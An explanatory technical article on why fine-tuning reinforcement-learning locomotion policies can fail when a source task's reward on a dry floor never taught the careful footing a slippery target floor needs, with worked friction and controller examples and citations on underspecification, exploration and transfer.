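# Why fine-tuning can fail when the source task's reward never taught the behaviour the target task needs

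## Rewards, friction and fine-tuning in simulated locomotion

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Training from scratch can take millions of steps, so researchers often take a policy (the function, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions) trained on one task, the source task, and continue training it on another, the target task. This further training is called fine-tuning.

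Fine-tuning can fail when the target task needs a behaviour that the source task's reward never taught. A robot that learned to run on a dry floor may lack the careful footing it needs on a wet one. With further training on the wet floor, it may learn that footing slowly, and may even end up performing worse than a robot trained there from scratch. Much of the evidence comes from simulated walking robots, because researchers can change the floor's friction in a simulator while keeping everything else the same.

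### What makes up a task

A state describes the situation at one moment, which for a walking robot includes the position and velocity of every body part. An action is a set of torques, one for each motorised joint. The dynamics are the rules that turn a state and an action into the next state, including the effects of gravity, mass and friction. The reward is a number the environment returns at each step.

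The usual goal of training is a high discounted return, which Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, define as a weighted sum of the rewards still to come. Written out term by term, it is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1}\, r_{T-1}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the action taken at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from following the policy from that state. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate this value, and use its estimates to update the policy.

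In *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018) consider families of tasks that share states and actions but vary in reward and dynamics. For a fixed body, a task is therefore defined by its reward and dynamics, and a target task can differ from its source in either. For example, training a robot to run backwards instead of forwards changes the reward, while putting it on a slicker floor changes the dynamics.

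Zhang and colleagues treat the two cases separately, and they describe both the reward function and the value function as staying the same when the dynamics change. This is too strong for the value function. A value is an expected sum of rewards over the states that the dynamics produce, so a slicker floor lowers the value of any state from which the robot will now slip and lose speed. The best policy can change too, even with the same reward function.

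### The standard bodies and their rewards

Most locomotion experiments use a few simulated bodies built on the physics engine MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact). Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page lists eleven environments in the Gymnasium software library. The foundation's pages *Half Cheetah*, *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* document the five runners and walkers that recur in research on transfer. The table gives their default settings in version 5, with $v$ for forward speed in metres per second, $a$ for the vector of joint torques and $F$ for the vector of contact forces.

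| Body | Shape | Torques | Observed numbers | Reward at each step | Episode ends early if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | flat (two-dimensional), front and back leg | 6 | 17 | v − 0.1‖a‖² | never |
| Hopper | flat, one leg | 3 | 11 | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | the torso drops or tilts too far |
| Walker2d | flat, two legs | 6 | 17 | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | the torso leaves its height range or tilts too far |
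| Ant | three-dimensional, four legs | 8 | 105 | 1 + v − 0.5‖a‖² − 0.0005‖F‖² | the torso leaves its height range |
| Humanoid | three-dimensional, two legs and two arms | 17 | 348 | 5 + 1.25v − 0.1‖a‖² − 0.0000005‖F‖² | the torso leaves its height range |

None of these bodies closely resembles a modern robot. In *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the Farama Foundation dates the models to around 2012, calls them unrealistic, and says current algorithms can solve even the hardest of the set. That applies to policies trained and tested in the same environment, not to policies moved between altered versions of it.

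The Ant reward shows how the terms work together:

$$r = 1 + \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} - 0.5\,\lVert a\rVert^2 - 0.0005\,\lVert F\rVert^2$$

The 1 is a bonus for staying up, which the robot receives at every step on which its torso stays between 0.2 and 1.0 metres above the ground. The next term is forward speed, the distance $\Delta x$ that the torso moves in one step divided by the step's duration $\Delta t$ of 0.05 seconds. The control cost penalises large torques, and the contact cost penalises large contact forces. An Ant that moves at 2 metres per second while applying 0.3 of its maximum torque at all eight joints earns 1 for staying up and 2 for speed, and loses 0.36 to the control cost. Its total is about 2.64 before the contact cost.

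That last deduction, the contact cost, is at most a tiny 0.039 per step, because the environment clips each of the 78 force and torque readings to between −1 and 1 before squaring it. Version 4 of the Ant left out the cost and the readings by default, so two papers on "Ant" may differ slightly in both reward and observations.

None of the five rewards contains a friction coefficient or a penalty for slipping. The contact cost is the closest term, but it discourages hard contact, and a sliding foot puts less sideways force on the ground than one that grips.

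Friction is part of the dynamics, and its value is set in the file that describes the robot and the floor, so the reward formula does not show it. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, for example, the left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. The developers set both to 1.9 in version 5 and noted that the right foot now slides less and needs more force to move.

On a slippery floor, the ordinary reward favours a gait that grips even without a friction term, because it rewards forward speed and a foot that slides backwards slows the robot down. The reward gives that gait no such advantage if the feet never slip.

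### When a foot slips

Coulomb friction is the simplest model of grip. In the version that Abaqus, an engineering simulation package, documents, two surfaces stick together until the sideways stress between them reaches a fixed fraction of the pressure pushing them together. Beyond that they slide. The fraction is the coefficient of friction, $\mu$. For a foot on a floor, the condition for holding is

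$$F_{\text{side}} \le \mu N$$

where $F_{\text{side}}$ is the sideways force and $N$ is the load, the force pressing the foot straight into the floor. MuJoCo expresses the same limit as a "friction cone", the set of contact forces that the floor can supply, and its documentation offers a handy way to picture the coefficient: it is the slope at which a flat object starts to slide under its own weight. A coefficient of 0.6 corresponds to a slope of about 31 degrees, and 0.4 to about 22.

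If a gait pushes each foot backward against the floor with a force 0.5 times the load on that foot, a foot carrying 10 newtons pushes with 5 newtons. A floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6 can resist up to 6 newtons, so the foot holds and the whole push drives the body forward. A floor with a coefficient of 0.4 can resist only 4 newtons, so the foot slides back and some of the effort moves the foot instead of the robot. A gentler gait with a ratio of 0.35 would hold on both floors.

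Lowering friction disrupts a gait only when the friction limit falls below the sideways push that the gait relies on. In the example, lowering the coefficient from 1.5 to 0.6 makes no difference because the feet hold at both values, but lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 makes them slip and ruins the gait. The size of a change in friction is therefore a poor guide to how much trouble it will cause a given policy.

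When two surfaces have different friction coefficients, MuJoCo uses the larger one unless the modeller has given one surface a higher priority. Walker2d's feet have a coefficient of 1.9, so lowering the floor's to 0.4 without changing its priority would leave the contact's coefficient at 1.9. An experimenter has to lower the feet's coefficient too or give the floor priority. MuJoCo also models contacts as slightly soft, which can let a foot creep a little even when the force on it is below the friction limit.

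### A quantity missing from the observations

In the standard environments, the friction coefficient is a hidden physical parameter. It affects what happens next, but the policy does not observe it directly. HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d supply only positions and velocities, and Ant adds contact forces. Humanoid supplies 348 numbers, including the masses and inertias of its body parts, but not the friction coefficient.

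This matters most for a policy without memory, which chooses each action from the current observation alone. Suppose such a policy starts from a standstill, once on a dry floor and once on a wet one. The observations can be identical until a foot slips, and while they are, the policy must choose its actions in the same way on both floors. It can respond only to the effects of low friction, such as a leg that suddenly moves faster than usual, and by then the slip has begun. A policy with memory, such as a recurrent network or a network that receives the last several observations, could infer the grip from an early slip and step more carefully from then on.

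If the target floor always has the same friction coefficient, a memoryless policy does not need to observe it, since training on that floor can in principle adjust the network's weights until the gait suits it. The missing reading matters when a single policy has to work on several floors, or when the friction changes over time, as in the Slippery Ant benchmark that Grieco and colleagues use, where the coefficient changes every two million steps.

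### Fine-tuning and its baseline

The simplest test of a pretrained policy is zero-shot transfer, which means running it on the target task with no further training. Fine-tuning continues training the policy on the target task. The natural baseline for fine-tuning is training from scratch, where a newly initialised network learns only the target task.

Fine-tuning doesn't always carry over everything the agent learned. In *Building a Subspace of Policies for Scalable Continual Learning*, Gaya, Doan and colleagues (2022) kept the policy's weights in their fine-tuning baselines but reset the critic and the stored experience at the start of every task. In these baselines, the agent therefore begins the target task with a policy already trained to move but no learned estimate of any state's value.

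Their measure of forward transfer, the effect of earlier tasks on a later one, is a subtraction:

$$T_i = P_i(\text{policy trained on tasks } 1,\dots,i) - P_i(\text{policy trained on task } i \text{ alone})$$

$P_i$ is the average total reward on task $i$. Both policies practise on that task for the same number of interactions, which was one million for most of the group's locomotion tasks, in a simulator called Brax. This number excludes the pretrained policy's practice on earlier tasks. A negative $T_i$, called negative transfer, therefore means that the policy with more total experience has done worse.

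Other researchers score the whole course of training instead of its end. *Continual World* (2021), a benchmark of robotic manipulation tasks, averages the success rate over the training period and compares it with the same average for a policy trained from scratch:

$$FT_i = \frac{AUC_i - AUC_i^{b}}{1 - AUC_i^{b}}$$

$AUC$ is the area under the training curve, scaled to between 0 and 1, and the superscript $b$ marks the from-scratch baseline. Dividing by $1 - AUC_i^{b}$ expresses the gain as a fraction of the largest possible gain over the baseline.

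The area-based score and the difference in final scores can have opposite signs for the same run. Suppose a policy trained from scratch climbs steadily from a success rate of 0 to 0.9, for an average of 0.45, while a pretrained policy starts at 0.6 and never improves. The area-based score is (0.6 − 0.45) / 0.55, or about +0.27, which suggests that pretraining helped, but the difference in final scores is −0.3. A policy that already runs well but lacks one necessary behaviour could easily start well and then plateau like this. The final score, measured after enough training for the baseline to level off, is therefore the better test of whether fine-tuning has supplied the missing behaviour, while the area-based score is better for judging whether pretraining saved time.

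*CORA* (2021), another benchmark suite, measures transfer by comparing an agent's score on a task before any training on it with the score of an agent acting at random. This avoids a separate from-scratch run for every task, which would roughly double the computation. But it is a weaker test, because a policy that keeps a robot upright and shuffling on a wet floor would beat random behaviour and could still end up behind a fresh network after both had trained there. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the reference point varies from one benchmark to another, so a report of "positive transfer" means little until the reader knows what the policy was compared with.

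## How a source reward can leave a needed behaviour unlearned

Fine-tuning starts from what the network learned in source training. Source training can fail in three ways to teach a behaviour that the target task needs.

The source reward may not depend on the behaviour. Suppose a robot earns reward only for running forward, and its next task is to run while carrying a tray of glasses on its back. If two gaits are equally fast, the one that keeps the back level earns no extra reward on any floor, because the reward does not include the back's tilt.

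The reward may also discourage the behaviour. The Ant's control cost deducts half the squared torque, so a gait that stiffens the legs in case of a slip loses reward at every step without one. A reward for speed alone can have the same effect. As long as the feet grip, a harder backward push moves the body forward faster, so training for speed on a dry floor favours hard pushes over gentler ones that would not slip on a slick floor.

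A behaviour can also go unlearned when the reward would favour it but the source environment never makes it useful. For example, on a floor where the feet never slip, a gait that recovers well from slips earns no extra reward under the ordinary running reward.

To find out which explanation applies, an experimenter can compare a policy that has the behaviour with one that lacks it, using the source reward on both floors:

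| Source reward | Effect of the behaviour on return, source floor | Effect on return, target floor |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to the behaviour | none | none |
| Works against it | lowers it | may raise or lower it |
| Would favour it, but the source never makes it useful | none | raises it |

When the source and target tasks share a reward formula and differ only in friction, careful footing must raise the return on the slick floor, or the target task would not need it. The basic explanation for why it wasn't learned is then that it was never useful on the dry floor. Careful footing often lowers the reward there too, since it tends to require extra torque or reduce speed.

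### A block on two floors

A sliding block is simple enough to work through in full. It has a mass of 1 kg and should move at 1 m/s. Its reward at each moment is minus the squared speed error, $-(1-v)^2$. The controller pushes it with a force

$$u = b + k(1 - v)$$

where $b$ is a constant force and the gain $k$ sets how much harder the controller pushes for each metre per second of missing speed. Training can adjust both numbers, so they play the part of a network's weights.

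Friction resists the moving block with a drag of $\mu m g$. The block settles at the speed where the push equals the drag:

$$v^* = 1 - \frac{\mu m g - b}{k}$$

At a friction coefficient of 0.2, the drag is 1.96 newtons. With $b = 1.96$ the fraction is zero, so the block settles at exactly 1 m/s for every positive $k$. Controllers with $k = 2$ and $k = 20$ both earn the best possible steady-state reward.

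When the same two controllers run on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, the drag rises to 5.89 newtons, which is 3.92 more than $b$ supplies. With $k = 20$ the block settles at 1 − 3.92/20, or about 0.80 m/s. With $k = 2$ the push at rest is only 1.96 + 2 = 3.96 newtons, so the block never starts. Any gain below 3.92 fails in the same way. This floor requires a strong response to speed error, which the steady-state reward on the first floor did not favour.

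The two controllers do differ slightly in their errors during start-up. From rest on the first floor, the speed error shrinks as $e^{-kt}$, so the total squared error is $1/(2k)$, which is 0.25 for $k = 2$ and 0.025 for $k = 20$. Averaged over a 50-second run, the squared errors are 0.005 and 0.0005. This difference favours the stronger controller, but noise in the measured returns could easily hide it.

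A cost on force can reverse the preference. Suppose the reward also deducts $c\,u^2$. Once the block is up to speed, both controllers push with the same 1.96 newtons, so only the start-up matters, and the total to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{2k} + \frac{c\,k}{2} + \text{terms that do not depend on } k$$

The force term is $c$ for the weak controller and $10c$ for the strong one, so the weak one earns more reward whenever $c$ is above 0.025. The best gain is $1/\sqrt{c}$, or about 3.2 at $c = 0.1$. That is too low to start the block moving on the second floor, so the penalty for wasted effort selects a controller that fails there.

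### What decides between equally good controllers

Without the force cost, the steady-state reward is flat along one direction of parameter space, so $k$ can change while the reward stays the same. The reward has no gradient in that direction, so something else determines where along it training ends up.

The final gain may depend on initialisation. If training follows the gradient of the steady-state squared error in small steps, the quantity $k^2 + (\mu m g - b)^2$ stays constant. A controller that starts with $b = 1$ and $k = 2$ ends with $b = 1.96$ and a gain of about 2.2, while one that starts with $k = 20$ ends with a gain of about 20.0. Both reach zero error on the training floor, and the initial gain almost entirely determines the final one.

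Noise can also determine which gain training favours. If random pushes disturb the block during training, its speed varies around 1 m/s with a variance proportional to $1/k$, so the higher gain earns more reward. Regularisation, which is any added pressure toward simpler or smaller solutions, may have the opposite effect. For example, a small penalty on large weights would shrink the gain.

Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, proved a related result for linear systems. Their controller multiplies the state by a matrix $K$ and is trained to bring the state to zero. Because training starts from only some directions of the state space and does not penalise control, infinitely many matrices minimise the training cost. These matrices give the same control on the starting states used in training but can differ arbitrarily in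 other directions.

Training begins at $K = 0$, and the proof shows that the controller still outputs exactly zero for any state at right angles to every state that training visited. It does nothing there because no update ever changed its initial setting. The result is better when the system's own motion carries it into new directions. In one construction the state cycles through all $D$ dimensions, and the error on the untrained directions falls to at most

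$$\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}$$

of the error of a controller that does nothing in them, where $H$ is the number of steps. With 5 dimensions and 20 steps, that is about 10%.

The theorem covers new starting states under unchanged dynamics, so it does not apply directly to a change in friction. But a slip also puts a robot into states that training on a dry floor may never have visited. Razin and colleagues point out that a control penalty can break the tie and leave a single best controller, but as the block shows, that controller may be the fragile one.

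### Ties between neural networks

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the best-scoring model has to rely on something that will not hold in use. A reward that discourages careful footing creates a structural conflict, while a floor on which careful footing is never useful leaves the policy underspecified.

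Their work suggests retraining several copies with different random seeds and running them all under the new conditions. A structural conflict should give every copy the same defect, while underspecification should make the copies differ. Differences between seeds are good evidence of underspecification, but identical failures do not rule it out. For example, if every copy of the block's controller starts with a gain near 2, they all fail on the rougher floor, even though the reward would have been just as high with a gain of 20.

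D'Amour and colleagues studied supervised learning, in which models learn from labelled examples. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found the same effect in reinforcement learning in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. They then had each agent choose between a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents went to the line and others to the gem, and most still moved through the maze competently.

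This is probably because the images encode yellow as red plus green. An agent can find the yellow line through either colour channel and earn the same reward, but one that happened to use the green channel would then go to the green line. The experiment shows that the random seed can affect which object an agent pursues, but not how often it affects which gait an agent learns.

Walking also allows many similar ties. *Walk These Ways* (Margolis and Agrawal, 2022) points out that walking on flat ground constrains the velocity of the body but not how the legs move. Its robot could sprint on slippery ground with a high stepping frequency but not with a low one. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the relevant set as all policies whose source return is within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. A careful gait belongs to that set if its return on the dry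 floor is less than $\varepsilon$ below the best, but ordinary training produces only one policy from the set.

The optimiser can influence which policy the agent learns from a given reward. *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) compares proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy, with a version that adds sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM looks for weights that still give a high return after the worst small change to them. Both versions were trained on the same reward at normal friction, with the same settings and five random seeds. The table gives their average returns at normal friction and at 0.88 times normal.

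| Body | PPO, normal | PPO, 0.88 | SAM+PPO, normal | SAM+PPO, 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,723 | 4,774 | 6,562 | 6,539 |
| Hopper | 3,075 | 1,580 | 3,500 | 2,728 |
| Walker2d | 4,996 | 4,756 | 5,073 | 5,134 |

When friction was cut by 12% on Hopper, the PPO policies lost almost half their return and the SAM policies lost about 22%. The SAM policies also did better at normal friction, so this is not a clean case of two methods performing equally on the source task and differently on the target. Walker2d comes closest, because the two methods were within 2% of each other at normal friction and only PPO's return fell on the slicker floor.

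The block shows why tolerance to changes in the weights can also give tolerance to friction. If $b$ is too low by $\delta$, the steady squared error is $\delta^2/k^2$, so a search for tolerant weights favours a high gain. Raising the drag by $\delta$ has the same effect as lowering $b$ by $\delta$, so the high gain also helps with friction.

Entropy regularisation, which rewards randomness in the policy's actions, may work in a similar way. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) proves that it makes policies robust to some disturbances in the dynamics, and the paper's simulations include tests with new obstacles and random external forces. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work that links entropy regularisation to flat optima like those SAM is designed to find.

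A policy's training return is therefore a poor guide to whether it will cope with a new floor. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) trained seven variants of PPO and tested them under changed physical parameters, including mass, friction and gravity. On Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, variants with higher training returns tended to do worse in the tests, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.48. With only seven variants, correlations of that size could be chance, and on a double pendulum the correlation was positive, at 0.32. Entropy regularisation usually improved the test results, and a smaller network often did too.

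### Unknown friction as a hidden state

The previous section treated friction as something a policy cannot observe. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue more generally that part of a policy's situation in a new environment is hidden, even when the observations describe the training task completely. This is because limited training does not determine which of many possible target environments the policy is in.

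They formalise this as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is a task in which the policy cannot see everything that matters, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. At the start of each episode, nature draws an environment $M$ from the probability distribution that remains after seeing the training evidence $D$. The policy then acts in $M$ without being told which environment it is. Its expected return at test time is

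$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

For a robot trained on one floor, each $M$ could be a floor with a different friction coefficient.

The policy that maximises this average can be very different from the best policy for the training floor. One of the paper's proofs uses two simple environments, which can be recast as floors. Suppose nine floors in ten are dry. Running earns 1 per step on a dry floor and −20 on a slick one, while standing still always earns 0. Running is the best policy on 90% of floors, but its average is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 per step. Even choosing at random between running and standing would halve the loss. Training only on a dry floor would still produce a policy that runs.

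The policy that does best on average across environments generally needs memory, because early experience in an episode carries information about the environment. Ghosh and colleagues show this with an agent that must name the item of clothing in a picture and loses a point for each wrong guess until it answers correctly. A standard algorithm learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so it repeated its wrong guesses on new pictures. An agent that ruled out each failed answer did better on new pictures, although the two performed equally well on the training pictures.

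Memory would also fix the block's weak controller. It could take the form of a third term in the force, equal to $q$ times the speed error accumulated so far. With $q = 1$, the block stays still on the rougher floor for about 1.9 seconds while this term builds up, then starts to move and settles at exactly 1 m/s. On the original floor, the total squared error from a standing start is still $1/(2k)$, or 0.25, whatever the value of $q$, so the speed reward does not favour learning the term even when that reward includes the start-up.

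The formal result concerns performance in a single episode with no further training, so it applies to zero-shot transfer and not to what fine-tuning could repair. It also requires a probability distribution that realistically describes the possible floors. It shows that ordinary training *can* do arbitrarily badly, not that it usually does. Adding randomness through an entropy bonus does not generally solve the problem, because the bonus ignores how uncertain the policy should be about its surroundings. Hidden friction causes no difficulty, though, if one policy is best on every plausible floor.

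### When a policy copes anyway

A policy may not learn a behaviour that source training left out, but this doesn't always happen. The block's strong controller got no reward for handling high friction, yet it kept 80% of its speed on the rougher floor because it corrects speed errors whatever their cause. A walking policy that learned to correct small stumbles may cope with a slick floor for the same reason.

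HalfCheetah appears to be a case of this. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports uniformly high transfer between HalfCheetah policies trained at different friction levels, and less consistent transfer when gravity changed. This fits Lee and Yoon's results, where a small cut in friction barely affected HalfCheetah but badly affected Hopper. Part of the explanation may be that a HalfCheetah episode never ends early, so a slip only slows it down. If Hopper slips and tilts too far, the episode ends and it loses the reward it could still have earned.

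Evidence from real robots is mixed. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) successfully transferred walking policies from a simulator to a four-legged Laikago robot without varying the simulated dynamics during training or adapting the policies on the robot. This surprised them, because earlier work with the same robot model had suggested that this approach would not be enough.

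In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested grip more directly. They trained one policy for a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot at a fixed friction coefficient of 1.0 and another at coefficients that varied between 0.6 and 1.0. The reward for both penalised slipping. On a wet vinyl sheet, the fixed-friction policy fell in three of ten trials while walking forward, while the varied-friction policy never fell. Both slipped when walking backward, and they performed similarly on carpet.

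The slip penalty did not prevent those three falls, which is expected if the high-friction floor rarely triggered the penalty. But the same policy did not fall in the other seven trials, and the comparison is small. If both policies were equally likely to fall, all three falls would happen with the fixed-friction policy about one time in ten. The experiment also used only one trained policy of each kind, so a different random seed might have changed the result.

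## Why training on the target task may not find the missing behaviour

Fine-tuning trains a policy on the target floor, but it can only reward things the policy does. At the start, the policy does what it learned on the source task, so training may not find careful footing even if that would raise the return.

### Credit goes to actions the policy tries

Fine-tuning repeats a loop. The policy runs on the target task, drawing each action at random from a distribution centred on its most likely action. The critic scores each action by comparing the return that followed it with the return predicted from that state. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make actions that did better than predicted more likely and the others less likely, and the adjusted policy collects the next batch of data.

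The adjustment follows the policy gradient, which Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, write as

$$\nabla_\theta V(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)} \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $V(s_0)$ for the value of the starting state. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Moving the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ makes that action more likely. The distribution $d$ describes how often the policy visits each state, weighting later visits less.

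Both averages are taken over the states the policy reaches and the actions it tries there. Careful footing therefore gets no credit if the policy never reaches the states where it matters, or reaches them but never steps carefully. An estimate made from recorded data has no term for an action that isn't in the data.

This problem is less severe because networks generalise. Credit for a slightly shorter stride can also make a much shorter one more likely, and a critic can estimate the score of an action the policy has never tried. Some algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), update the policy directly from these estimates. But the estimates are based on nearby data, so the policy must already have tried something closer to the missing behaviour and scored better for it.

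Agarwal and colleagues note that a policy that never reaches a rewarding state has a gradient of exactly zero, however poor it is. For policies with a separate parameter for each state and action, they also prove a bound of the form

$$\text{shortfall from the best policy} \;\le\; \max_s \frac{d^{\star}(s)}{d(s)} \times \text{largest gain the gradient offers}$$

where $d^{\star}$ describes the states that the best policy visits. Suppose the best policy on a wet floor spends 10% of its time in a low crouch, and the current policy spends 0.01% of its time there. The ratio is then at least 1,000, so a gradient that offers a gain of only 0.001 is compatible with a shortfall of 1. A small gradient is good evidence of a good policy only if the policy already visits the states that the best one would. *PC-PG* (2020) likewise links vanishing policy gradients to poor coverage of the states, especially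 when rewards are sparse.

In locomotion tasks, the standard bodies earn reward for forward speed at every step, so the reward is not sparse. A policy that slips will usually still get somewhat different rewards for different actions. But even a reward given at every step can become the same across actions.

### The block that never starts

For example, the sliding block's weak controller, with $b = 1.96$ and $k = 2$, pushes the resting block with 3.96 newtons. On the floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, friction can resist up to 5.89 newtons. The block stays still, so the reward is −1 at every moment.

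Raising either $b$ or $k$ by 0.1 increases the push to 4.06 newtons, but the reward stays at −1. Every controller whose $b$ and $k$ add up to less than 5.89 earns that same reward, so the gradient is zero. Yet a controller with $b = 5.89$ and the same $k$ would bring the block to exactly 1 m/s.

A penalty on force makes this worse. If the reward also deducts $0.01u^2$, the stuck controller loses 1.16 at each moment, and it can reduce that loss to 1 by not pushing. Moving at 1 m/s would reduce it to 0.35. There is now a gradient, but it points towards weaker pushes and away from the solution.

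Without the force cost, random exploration can free the block. If the controller adds a normally distributed random force with a mean of zero to each push, the block moves only when that force is at least 1.92 newtons.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that one draw moves the block | Expected number in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 N | 6 in 100,000 | 0.06 |
| 1 N | 2.7 in 100 | 27 |
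| 2 N | 17 in 100 | 168 |

With a standard deviation of 0.5 newtons, the block moves only about once in 17 runs of 1,000 actions. In a run where it doesn't move, every action receives the same reward, so an accurate critic scores them all as average and the weights do not change. With a standard deviation of 2 newtons, the block moves many times in each run, and the harder pushes that move it receive credit.

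If we count only the reward from the next short time step, the expected gradient is roughly proportional to the chance of moving the block. It is therefore about 2,800 times larger with 2 newtons of noise than with 0.5, although the noise is only four times larger. Once the average push starts to rise, the block moves more often and learning speeds up.

More noise has a drawback for a walking robot. Large random torques at every joint can make it fall, particularly on a slick floor, and a robot that keeps falling collects little data about how to walk there.

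### Converged policies explore narrowly

A policy is likely to have little noise left after source training. Once it has found a good gait, most random deviations reduce reward, so training narrows the distribution of actions. A new network usually starts with a wider distribution. Many of its actions are useless, but it may try the hard push or short stride that the pretrained policy almost never tries. This is one way a pretrained policy can end up performing worse than a network trained from scratch.

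Researchers measure the width of the distribution by its entropy, which is higher when the policy's choices are more varied. Cutting the block's noise from 2 newtons to 0.5 lowers the entropy by only $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, but makes the useful push about 2,800 times rarer.

Much of the recent evidence on this narrowing comes from language models. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many policy-gradient algorithms lower entropy during training. Models trained with methods that maintained entropy performed better and remained easier to train on new environments. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, that convergence during fine-tuning hinders exploration, and they changed the objective to reward a varied set of attempts.

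A learning curve can flatten before the policy reaches the highest reward it could learn to get. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes training a research agent that uses search tools over more than 75 turns. The agent's entropy dropped sharply while its reward was still below the level it would eventually reach. Resuming from a saved checkpoint with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate brought the reward to a new plateau. A walking policy that levels off during fine-tuning may also have stopped trying alternatives, though none of these language-model experiments tested gaits.

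Theory gives some support for keeping the distribution wide. Agarwal and colleagues found that gradients can be vanishingly small when a policy is poor and almost deterministic. They added a penalty that grows as any action's probability approaches zero, and proved that training with it gets close to the best policy in a bounded number of updates. The proof assumes exact gradients and a finite set of states and actions, and neither assumption holds for a walking robot.

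### When random deviations are not enough

Careful footing may require a sequence of unusual actions, and independent noise at each time step is a poor way to find one. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for two tasks that share states, actions and reward but differ in dynamics, such as walking on a dry floor and walking on a wet one.

The argument begins with a standard guarantee that, if the probabilities of the next state differ by at most $\epsilon$ between the two tasks, the best source policy loses at most $2H^2\epsilon$ on the target, where $H$ is the number of steps. In a 100-step task that pays up to 1 per step, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 limits the loss to 20 out of a possible 100.

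Removing the remaining loss can be much harder. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct a case in which an agent that runs the source policy with some actions replaced by random ones needs on the order of $2^H$ episodes to get its shortfall below a fixed level. The case is a variant of the combination lock, a classic problem in which the agent has to get a long sequence of actions right.

Exploring from a pretrained policy can be far worse than starting with no policy. Suppose the lock has 20 steps with two actions at each, and the source policy always picks the wrong one. An agent that acts completely at random opens the lock about once in a million episodes. An agent that follows the source policy but acts at random 20% of the time picks the right action with probability 0.1 at each step, so it succeeds about once in $10^{20}$ episodes.

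This result is a worst case, and its proof keeps the source policy fixed while the agent collects data. Ordinary fine-tuning updates the policy during training, so partial progress can make the next step easier to find. A combination lock gives no reward until the whole sequence is correct, but a slightly faster gait that slips a little less already earns more reward.

Wagenmaker and colleagues propose using the source task to learn how to explore. They train a set of policies that together reach many different states, then run them on the target task, switching to random actions partway through an episode. They prove that the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with $H$, provided the two tasks are similar enough and the source policies can reach all the relevant features of the source environment. The proof needs the random actions because policies that cover the source environment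 well may still miss something in the target.

In another test of the idea, a real Franka robot arm learned to push a puck in all six trials when it started with exploratory policies from the simulator, and in none of six when it started with the policy trained to solve the task in simulation. This is strong evidence for one manipulation task, but it doesn't show how large the benefit would be for walking.

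### Solutions separated by a barrier

A policy can also fail to reach a better solution because all the policies in between are worse. *Transfer Reinforcement Learning across Homotopy Classes* (Cao, Kwon and Sadigh, 2021) develops this explanation with the example of a car that has learned to pass an obstacle on the right and must now pass it on the left.

Two trajectories with the same start and end are homotopic if one can be bent continuously into the other without touching a barrier. A homotopy class is a set of trajectories that are all homotopic to each other. In this example, the routes to the left of the obstacle form one class and the routes to the right form another. Cao and colleagues also count any set of states with a large negative reward as a barrier, so a forbidden joint angle can be one.

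The argument is that small updates change the weights almost continuously. If the policy and dynamics are continuous, the trajectories also change continuously, so they must hit the obstacle as they move from right to left. The collision penalty then produces a large gradient back towards the right. The argument applies only to small updates, since a large one could move the trajectories past the obstacle without a collision.

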